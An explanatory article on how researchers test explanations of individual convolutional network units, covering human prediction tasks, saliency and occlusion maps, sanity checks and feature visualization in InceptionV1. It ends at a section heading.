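# Testing explanations of convolutional network units by how well people predict what the units do

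## Convolutional units and the idea of a prediction test

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. Training sets the numbers inside the layers, and nobody writes down what any part of the network is for. Researchers have therefore devised several kinds of picture to show what a part responds to: heat maps laid over a photograph, synthetic images, or the photographs that activate the part most strongly. One way to test whether people learn anything true from such a picture is to show it to them, then ask them to predict how the part will respond to new images. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception with simple, repeated choices.

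### From an image to one number

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, say three positions high, three wide and as deep as the layer's input. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies every weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. It then shifts the filter and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the whole input. For filter *k* at position (*x*, *y*), and leaving aside the size of the shift, the result is

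z_k[x, y] = b_k + Σ w_k[i, j, c] · a[x + i, y + j, c]

where *a* is the layer's input, the sum runs over the positions *i*, *j* in the patch and over the input's depth *c*, *w_k* are the filter's weights and *b_k* is its constant. A further step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative results with zero before the next layer receives them.

The grid of values that one filter produces for one image is an activation map. A layer with 256 filters has 256 channels, each holding one filter's map. A filter's weights stay the same across the image, so high values at the top left and bottom right of its map indicate the same pattern in two places. It therefore makes sense to treat a channel as a single thing, and in prediction tests "unit" normally means one channel. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues,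 2021) uses the word this way. An earlier paper from the same group, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), uses "feature map" for the same object.

A map is awkward to ask people about, so experimenters reduce it to its spatial average. For a map of height *H* and width *W*:

s_k = (1 / HW) Σ z_k[x, y]

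With one number per image, an experimenter can rank a whole dataset for a given unit and say which of two images activates it more. Borowski and colleagues take the values before the ReLU, so the average can fall below zero and the lowest-ranked images are those that suppress the unit. Averaging discards how the activation is spread across the map, so a small, strong detection can get the same score as a faint pattern all over the image. On a 14 × 14 map, for example, a value of 19.6 at one position and zero elsewhere gives an average of 0.1, as does a value of 0.1 at all 196 positions.

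It helps to keep the channel apart from two neighbours. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, write a neuron as layer[x, y, z], one cell of one map, whose value depends on what appears in one part of the image. A channel is layer[:, :, z], the whole map. A class output, or logit, is the network's final score for one label. Training ties each class output to a name, "tabby cat" for instance, whereas a channel has no name and no answer key against which to check an explanation. (Usage is loose here: much of the literature calls channels "neurons".)

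### InceptionV1

Most of the prediction tests use one network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They entered it as GoogLeNet, and both names are still used.

The network takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A few ordinary convolutional and pooling layers reduce it to a 28 × 28 grid with 192 channels. Nine Inception modules follow, which interpretability researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module sends its input through four parallel branches. The first applies 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position. The second and third apply 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters respectively, each after a 1 × 1 step that reduces the number of channels to save computation. The fourth, a pooling branch, takes the largest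 value in each neighbourhood and then applies 1 × 1 filters. The module then stacks the outputs of the four branches.

| Module | Grid | 1 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | Pooling | Channels in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
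| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

These figures from Szegedy and colleagues add up to 5,488 channels. The trained copy that Borowski and colleagues used has 5,484, because the 3 × 3 branch of its mixed4a layer has 204 channels, four fewer than in the original. Every experiment with human participants tests only a sample of the channels.

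After mixed5b, the last module, the network averages each channel over its 7 × 7 grid and computes the 1,000 class scores from those averages. The spatial average in this module is therefore close to a quantity the network uses, although the network averages after the ReLU. In the other eight modules, the average is a summary computed by the experimenter, and the next layer receives the full map.

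### What units respond to

Channels in the early modules respond mostly to textures and simple local patterns, as the overview of every channel in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* illustrates. Later channels respond more often to objects and their parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 unit by unit. They described curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and a later unit that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face.

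Other units are hard to describe this way. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues examined whether a subtle shared property explained this and concluded that it did not, because synthetic images for the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items. A unit that responds to dog heads facing left or right is not polysemantic, because both cases belong to one idea. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on human judgement about which things are related.

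Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has units by spreading a feature over many units. This does little harm as long as the features that share a unit seldom occur together. They found a fairly clean car detector in mixed4c, and the next layer spread its signal over units that mainly respond to dogs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a method for splitting such units, gives the example of a unit for dogs, violins and oceans.

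### Why a convincing picture is not enough

Channel 143 of mixed4a shows how a single synthetic image can mislead. The unit responds mostly to fur texture, but its synthetic image has eyes and downward-curving edges, which make it look like a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* presents a more varied set of images generated for the same unit, in which some have no eyes and one has upward curves. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

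Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this danger is general. A vivid graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, even if it misrepresents the network. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye may unintentionally pick the best-looking units and see what they expected to see. An optimised image can also be unrepresentative. For a unit that responds to random noise, for example, the "optimal" input may be a grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate the unit. Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating falsifiable hypotheses, quantifying them, and running controlled experiments to test whether methods meant to inform people actually do so.

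They rank example hypotheses by how testable they are. The lowest is the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which no observation could refute. The highest predicts a measurable effect. It says that switching off units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity, while a rival hypothesis about combinations of units predicts a different pattern. "This unit detects dogs" would rank near the bottom. "Of these two photographs, the left one gives the higher average" is much better, because it can be checked by running the network. It still ranks below the highest hypothesis, because a person could predict a unit perfectly without knowing what the rest of the network does with it.

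Researchers still make this demand. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims fall short, though their cases come mainly from language models.

Falsifiable claims about units can also be tested without participants. Olah and colleagues want such claims, on the model of natural science. For the curve detectors, they drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until the response faded, read the detection procedure off the weights and then rebuilt it by hand. These tests give stronger evidence about the units than any questionnaire, but they do not show whether somebody who looks at a picture of a unit comes away with the right idea of it, which is what matters for an explanation meant for people.

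### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The usual template for such tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish evaluation in a real application, for example with doctors making diagnoses, from evaluation with people on simplified tasks and from evaluation by a formula with no people at all. Two of their simplified tasks concern prediction:

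- In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, regardless of what the correct output would be.
- In counterfactual simulation, a person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what to change in the input to obtain a different output.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) shifts the second definition slightly. In its version of counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the original input, the output and the explanation, then predicts how the model will behave after the experimenter alters the input.

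Both tasks originally concerned a model's final output, but they can be applied to a unit by replacing that output with the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues did this for forward simulation and, to their knowledge, were the first to test how well people predict a network's intermediate activations. Zimmermann and colleagues built a counterfactual version, in which participants see two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judge which copy activates the unit more. Procedures vary a good deal in other studies, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, complained of "a serious need for consensus" on how to run forward simulation.

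Most of the unit experiments use the same format. The participant sees reference images, which serve as the explanation of the unit, and makes a prediction about two query images by picking one of them. In this two-alternative forced choice, someone who guesses will be right half the time. (The "binary forced choice" of Doshi-Velez and Kim is a different task, in which people pick the explanation they find better.) Participants don't have to estimate an activation on an unfamiliar scale, or even know what an activation is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that they were looking for a computer program's "favorite images".

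Fifty per cent is not always the right comparison, because the query images themselves contain clues. A participant who knows nothing about the unit may reasonably guess that covering an animal matters more than covering the sky behind it. A control group therefore sees the query images without any references, and its accuracy is the no-reference baseline. Only accuracy above this baseline can be credited to the explanation.

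### One invented trial

Suppose a unit in mixed4d responds to eyes, but nobody knows this yet. The references are nine photographs that activate it strongly, all dogs' faces seen from the front, and nine that activate it least, all plates of food or empty fields. The query images are a terrier's face and a bowl of noodles. The unit's average activation is 3.2 for the terrier and −0.8 for the noodles, so the terrier is the correct answer, and the participant picks it.

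Several beliefs would have led there. The table shows what each of them implies in this trial and in two harder ones.

| The participant's belief about the unit | Terrier or noodles | Terrier with eyes covered or with muzzle covered | Sleeping dog or human face with open eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It responds to dogs' faces | Terrier | No clear choice | Sleeping dog |
| It responds to eyes | Terrier | Muzzle covered | Human face |
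| It responds to fur | Terrier | No clear choice | Sleeping dog |
| It does not respond to food or fields | Terrier | No clear choice | No clear choice |

All four beliefs lead to the right answer in the first trial, so a correct choice shows only that the participant learned something from the references or guessed well. In the second trial, only the belief about eyes leads reliably to the right answer, and in the third, the beliefs about faces and fur lead to the wrong one. Participants can form these mistaken beliefs partly because of the references. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so natural photographs make it hard to tell which of the two drives the unit. Advocates of synthetic images claim that optimisation can separate them. The counterfactual test could refute that claim, which the choice between the terrier and the noodles could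 not do.

The problem in the last row of the table occurs in practice. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with uninformative images from the middle of the ranking. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, presumably by ruling out whatever resembled the weakly activating images.

A wrong answer must be interpreted just as carefully. Suppose the unit also responds to the fronts of cars, but all nine strong references happen to show dogs, and the query images are a parked car and a fluffy cushion. A participant who has learned everything the references show will choose the cushion and be wrong. This error fairly counts against the explanation, because the nine photographs left out half of what the unit responds to.

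## Making saliency and occlusion maps for one unit

A photograph that strongly activates a unit also contains much that has no effect on it. Researchers use saliency maps and occlusion maps to find the parts that do affect the unit. Each map is made for one unit and one image. A saliency map uses derivatives to show how quickly the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. To make an occlusion map, researchers cover one part of the image at a time, run the network again and record how much the activation changes. The two maps can disagree because changing a pixel slightly is a different intervention from covering a whole region.

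### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the basic method for class scores. They begin with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image *x*₀ a linear function approximates it. With a hidden unit's activation *a* in place of the class score, this gives

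a(x) ≈ a(x₀) + Σ g_i · (x_i − x₀,i), where g_i = ∂a/∂x_i at x₀

and the derivatives *g_i* take over the role of the weights. The procedure for a unit is then as follows.

1. Choose the scalar to differentiate. This is either the channel mean *s_k* or the value *z_k*[*x*, *y*] at one position of the activation map, usually the highest.
2. Run the image forward, then backpropagate from that scalar to the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. A single backward pass yields a derivative for every pixel and colour, which for a 224 × 224 image makes 150,528 numbers.
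3. Reduce the three colour values at each pixel to one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05.
4. Scale the result to a fixed range and display it as a grey image or as a heat map over the photograph.

The gradient of a channel's mean activation is the mean of the gradients at all positions, so a pixel that raises one cell of the activation map and lowers its neighbour by the same amount gets a value of zero, though it would be bright in a map for either cell alone. Participants in prediction tests have to predict the channel mean, so a map for one cell explains a different number. If the scalar is taken after the ReLU rather than before it, every cell whose value was negative before the ReLU has a derivative of zero and contributes nothing to the map.

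Absolute values discard the direction of an effect, so a region that suppresses the unit can look exactly like one that excites it. At the pixel in step 3, for example, more green would lower the activation, but the map shows only that the pixel matters. Keeping the signs and showing them in two colours avoids this problem. Scaling each map separately also hides how sensitive the unit is, because the brightest pixel looks equally bright whether the unit is very sensitive to it or hardly at all.

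Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with a network trained on image labels but not on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which suggests that the bright pixels tend to fall on the object. They warn that a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of the object. However, they tested maps for class scores, and a hidden unit has no object outline to check its map against.

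Several variants modify the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the definitions of the common ones. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the resulting maps, which makes them less grainy. Integrated gradients adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image *x̄*, usually black, to the actual image:

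IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂a(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed their method for hidden units. They run an image through the network, keep one activation in the layer of interest, set all the others to zero, and send the remaining value back to the pixels through the network's operations in reverse order. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so it cannot be undone exactly. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum during the forward pass, calling these records switches, and put values back in those positions. They then set negative values to zero, apply the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, and repeat these steps for the layer below.

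"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows each unit's nine strongest activations projected back to pixels, beside the matching patches of photograph. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed grass in the background of each, which a person looking at the foreground objects could easily have missed.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that this "deconvolution" computes nearly the same thing as the gradient. The two differ only at the ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal wherever the forward input to the ReLU was negative, because small changes to that input don't affect the ReLU's output. Deconvolution ignores the forward input and stops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied both rules together and named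 the result guided backpropagation. The table gives four invented cases.

| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, an earlier neuron is active and lowers the chosen unit's activation. The gradient keeps this information, but guided backpropagation deletes it. Springenberg and colleagues designed the method that way to keep such neurons out of the picture, and the pictures are much cleaner. Guided backpropagation also works without switches. In a network that Springenberg and colleagues built without max pooling, it gave recognisable structure for the higher layers and deconvolution did not.

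However, the values no longer have a definite meaning. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither method computes a true gradient. A guided map can't be used, as an ordinary gradient map can, to calculate what a small change to the image would do. Participants who rely on a guided map also get no hint of anything in the image that suppresses the unit.

### Activation maps and relevance for one channel

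The map that takes the least compute is the unit's activation map, stretched to the size of the photograph. The forward pass has already produced it, so no backward pass is needed. In InceptionV1, each cell of a 14 × 14 grid then covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, and each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a square of 32 × 32. The stretched map shows where the channel responded but not which pixels caused the response, because each cell depends on an area of the image much larger than its own square.

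Grad-CAM, a popular method for class scores, gives the same result when applied to a unit in the unit's own layer. As Adebayo and colleagues define it, Grad-CAM weights each channel's map by the average gradient of the score over that map, adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values. If the score is the mean of channel *k* on a 14 × 14 grid, channel *k* gets a weight of 1/196 and every other channel gets zero. This leaves the activation map of channel *k*, rescaled and with its negative values removed.

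Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the activation instead of differentiating it. The chosen neuron starts with its own activation as its "relevance" and passes this down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the simplest version,

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / Σ_h a_h · w_hj) · R_j

where *a_i* is the activation of input *i* and *w_ij* is its weight to neuron *j*. A neuron with an activation of 6, made up of contributions of 4 and 2, passes on 4 and 2. In practice people mix several versions of the rule. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, for instance, used different rules for the first layer, the convolutional layers, the pooling layers and the final dense layers, with a setting in the convolutional layers that fell from 1.0 to 0.01 with depth. Anyone who reports such a map has to report the rules too.

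Concept relevance propagation restricts the procedure to one channel. It starts at a class output, goes down to the layer of interest, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. The map then shows where in the image this channel supported that class. The procedure can also start at the channel itself, with no class involved, and the resulting map can be very different. For example, a unit may respond strongly to the grass around a dog but contribute almost nothing to the score for "pomeranian". Someone predicting the unit's activation needs the map that starts at the channel.

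### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, for each position of the square, the total activation of one unit in the fifth layer. An occlusion map usually shows the drop:

D(p) = a(x) − a(x with patch p covered)

In the invented trial, the terrier image gave an activation of 3.2. If a patch over the eyes lowers this to 1.1, D is 2.1 and the eyes supported the response. If a patch over the collar raises it to 3.5, D is −0.3 and something about the collar was reducing the response. Each pixel's value can be the average of D over all the patches that covered it.

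A saliency or occlusion map for the network's class score cannot replace a map for the unit, because the two can depend on different parts of an image. In one of the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus partly covered, the strongest unit in the fifth layer depended on the lettering on a car, while the class score depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest unit responded to people's faces, while the class score depended on a dog.

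Three settings determine the map: the size of the patch, the stride (the distance between neighbouring positions) and the fill. The first two fix the cost. With a 90-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image and a stride of 10, the patch can start at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 130, which makes 14 positions in each direction and 14 × 14 = 196 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. (The last patch stops four pixels short of the edge, so a thin strip on two sides never gets covered.) Other settings on the same image come out like this:

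| Patch width | Stride | Positions in each direction | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 14 | 196 |
| 90 | 1 | 135 | 18,225 |
| 11 | 3 | 72 | 5,184 |
| 5 | 5 | 44 | 1,936 |
| 5 | 1 | 220 | 48,400 |

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) recommends covering patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels as a compromise. Compared with covering single pixels, this divides the number of forward passes by the area of the patch but makes the map coarser. The saving depends on patches that do not overlap. As the table shows, the number of passes depends far more on the stride than on the patch size. A gradient map takes only one forward and one backward pass for each unit, but the difference in computation is smaller when many units share an image, because each forward pass in occlusion gives the activation of every channel in the network.

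Patch size also determines what the map can distinguish. A 90-pixel square hides 16% of a 224 × 224 image and can cover a whole face, so a large drop in activation doesn't show whether the eyes or the muzzle mattered. An 11-pixel square hides about 0.25% and may leave so much of the pattern visible that the activation barely changes. Zimmermann and colleagues used the 90-pixel square for their counterfactual test, placing it at the two positions that gave the highest and lowest activation.

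Any choice of fill can affect the map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite images, points out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, so a "black" patch does not represent the absence of anything. Zimmermann and colleagues filled each patch with the average colour of the pixels it covered. This blends in better, but over clear blue sky it changes almost nothing, so D will be close to zero even for a unit that responds to clear blue sky. Any flat patch also adds four straight edges and four corners to the image, which may excite a unit that detects edges or corners. A simple precaution is to make the map twice with different fills and distrust any places where D changes sign between the two maps.

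### The part of the image that drives a unit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure how much of a unit's theoretical receptive field actually affects its activation. The theoretical receptive field is the square of pixels that could affect one cell of the unit's activation map, and it can be calculated by working back through the network's filter sizes and strides.

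For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random 11 × 11 patch in a different position, spaced three pixels apart, and recorded how much the activation changed. This gave one "discrepancy map" per image. The pattern that excites a unit can appear anywhere in an image, so they centred each map on the position with the highest activation before averaging the maps. They did this for two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise ImageNet's objects and the other 205 kinds of scene. The table gives the width of the region in pixels.

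| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first pooling layer, the measured and theoretical sizes nearly agree. By the last pooling layer, the measured region has only about a seventh of the theoretical area, with a spread of about 20 pixels around the average width. It is still larger than one cell of this layer's 6 × 6 activation map, which would be less than 40 pixels wide when the map is stretched. Zhou and colleagues then used the measured regions to cut the relevant parts out of each unit's top images, and asked crowd workers to name what the parts had in common.

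The average is easiest to trust for a unit that responds mainly to one pattern. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the average would blend two differently shaped regions into one.

### A unit with two sufficient inputs

Some units defeat gradients and occlusion together, and a toy example is enough to show how. Suppose a unit has two inputs and a ceiling:

a = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

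Let *x*₁ be 1 if a left eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be the same for a right eye. The unit's activation is min(*s*, 1), where *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. With both eyes visible, *s* is 2 and the activation is 1. A network can build this unit from a single ReLU, since min(*s*, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*).

At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the inputs sum to 2, well above the unit's ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either input leaves the activation at 1 and both derivatives are zero. Covering only the left eye gives an activation of min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, and covering only the right eye also gives 1, so both values of D are zero. But covering both eyes reduces the activation to 0.

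| Map | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | What a viewer would predict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Covering both eyes changes nothing | The activation falls from 1 to 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | Covering both eyes changes nothing | The activation falls from 1 to 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | Covering one eye halves the activation | The activation stays at 1 |

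These maps are all correct. The gradient is zero because small changes have no effect, and each D correctly gives the effect of covering one eye. But viewers may wrongly conclude from two zeros that eyes don't matter to this unit. They would then expect a face with open eyes and a face with none to activate it equally, when the true values are 1 and 0. Integrated gradients gives the two inputs credit that adds up to the whole response, but it leads to a different error, because viewers will naturally read 0.5 as the amount the response would drop if one eye were covered.

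Guided backpropagation does even worse. At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.2 the unit is below its ceiling and both derivatives are 1, so both inputs matter. But in the version built from one ReLU, the gradient passed back to that ReLU is negative, so guided backpropagation sets it to zero and returns zero for both inputs.

Because of this kind of redundancy, the true regions that Zhou and colleagues measured may be larger than the sizes in the table. If an 11-pixel patch hides one of two parts that can replace each other, the activation does not change, so neither part appears in the discrepancy map.

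The remedy is to cover several parts of the image at once. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same criticism of single patches and describes methods such as LIME and RISE, which cover random combinations of regions and estimate each region's influence from many trials. One could also test every pair of patches. With 196 patch positions there are 19,110 pairs, which is feasible for a few images but not for thousands, and pairs would still miss a pattern with three interchangeable parts. If the parts are close together, as eyes are, a larger patch can cover them with less computation.

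### Sanity checks and the replies to them

The toy unit shows how a faithful map can mislead. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image, needs no network or training, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps.

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of saliency maps in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the class output down, and compared the map before and after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned ought to change a lot. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran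 these tests on an Inception v3 network for ImageNet and on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network had become random, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was still similar, so a person looking at the unsigned maps would have noticed little change. But the signs became scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost at once.

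Adebayo and colleagues partly explained why saliency maps resemble edge maps. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, whatever the filter's weights are.

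Two replies affect how far these results can be trusted. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the results depended on the choice of images. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, so the similarity is weak evidence about the method. They therefore joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture from the first group. On these pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, just as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but argue that with better images the test no longer separates the methods.

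Binder and colleagues went further and argued that the test favours noisy maps. Its usual similarity measures give their lowest values to maps that vary at random from pixel to pixel, so a method that outputs pure noise scores very well, and gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise. The test can also penalise faithful maps, because randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead covered regions in the order given by each map and measured the change in the class score, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient. However, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests of this type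 often do not reliably distinguish valid maps from randomly generated ones.

Researchers still run the randomisation test but claim less from it. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, applied it to 40 images. After the classifier's weights were randomised, the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the earlier layers were randomised too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that much of its map reflects low-level image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that some of this persistence may be legitimate. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a correlation of about 1.00 for one version of relevance propagation, and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic with known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)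 calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparison with a randomised network should become a standard hypothesis test, but calls passing it "a low bar".

All of these results concern class outputs, and the test must be changed to work for a hidden unit. A unit's activation does not depend on the layers above it, so randomising those layers leaves the unit's maps unchanged. The randomisation has to begin at the unit's own layer and work down. Comparing the maps of different units for the same image is also useful. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi in which some backward-pass methods hardly distinguished one neuron from another. If the map for an eye unit looks like the map for a grass unit, participants cannot learn from the maps how the two units differ. This comparison should use photographs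 that contain both eyes and grass, following Yona and Greenfeld.

### Covered images are unlike training images

Occlusion maps depend on the network by construction, so they are unlikely to fail a randomisation test. But a photograph with a flat square in it resembles almost nothing in ImageNet. The drop D combines the effect of losing what lay under the patch with the effect of the patch itself, and a single map cannot separate the two. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* and *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* both still treated this as an open problem in 2025.

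Some methods reduce this problem. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with a blurred copy of the same image, which avoids hard edges and keeps the colours plausible. Simonyan and colleagues blanked out random parts of their training images, so blank patches would not have been new to their network. A more thorough approach is the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied to its own maps. The test deletes the pixels that a map marks as most important from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If accuracy collapses, the deleted pixels carried the information, and unfamiliar patches can't explain the drop because the new classifier was trained on images that contained them.

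Retraining doesn't solve this problem for a hidden unit, because the new network learns its own channels, and its channel 143 need not correspond to channel 143 of the old one. About the best one can do is use a blurred fill and make a second map with a different fill.

The problem is more serious when an experimenter uses an occlusion map as an explanation than when they use covered photographs as test questions. If the experimenter asks participants which of two covered photographs activates a unit more, the network's output for those images is the correct answer by definition, however odd they look. But participants who are shown an occlusion map as an explanation will apply it to ordinary photographs, which have no patch, so any effect of the patch itself will be a false clue about the unit.

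## Making feature visualizations and choosing example images

A saliency or occlusion map explains a unit's response to one photograph. To show what a unit responds to in general, researchers use images that activate it strongly. Images synthesised by optimisation are called feature visualizations, and those found in a dataset are called natural exemplars. Optimisation can produce images that no dataset contains, but it also tends to produce patterns that have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs. Much of the technical work on feature visualization goes into suppressing those patterns.

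### Activation maximization

The synthetic method uses the same derivatives as a saliency map. Instead of displaying them, it changes the image in the direction they indicate, then computes them again for the changed image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update rule, which for the channel mean *s_k* are

x* = argmax s_k(x) and x ← x + η · ∂s_k/∂x

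where *η* is the step size. In practice:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute *s_k*.
3. Backpropagate from *s_k* to the pixels, as for a saliency map.
4. Add *η* times the derivative to each pixel value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred or several thousand times.

Subtracting instead of adding in step 4 gives an image that suppresses the unit, which an experimenter can use as a minimally activating reference. The procedure finds only a local maximum, so different starting images can give different results.

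The timeline in *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to a 2009 University of Montreal report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and notes that they constrained the image very little. Later researchers mostly kept the procedure and added constraints. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image during optimisation, and Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted it at random.

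### Why the plain version gives noise

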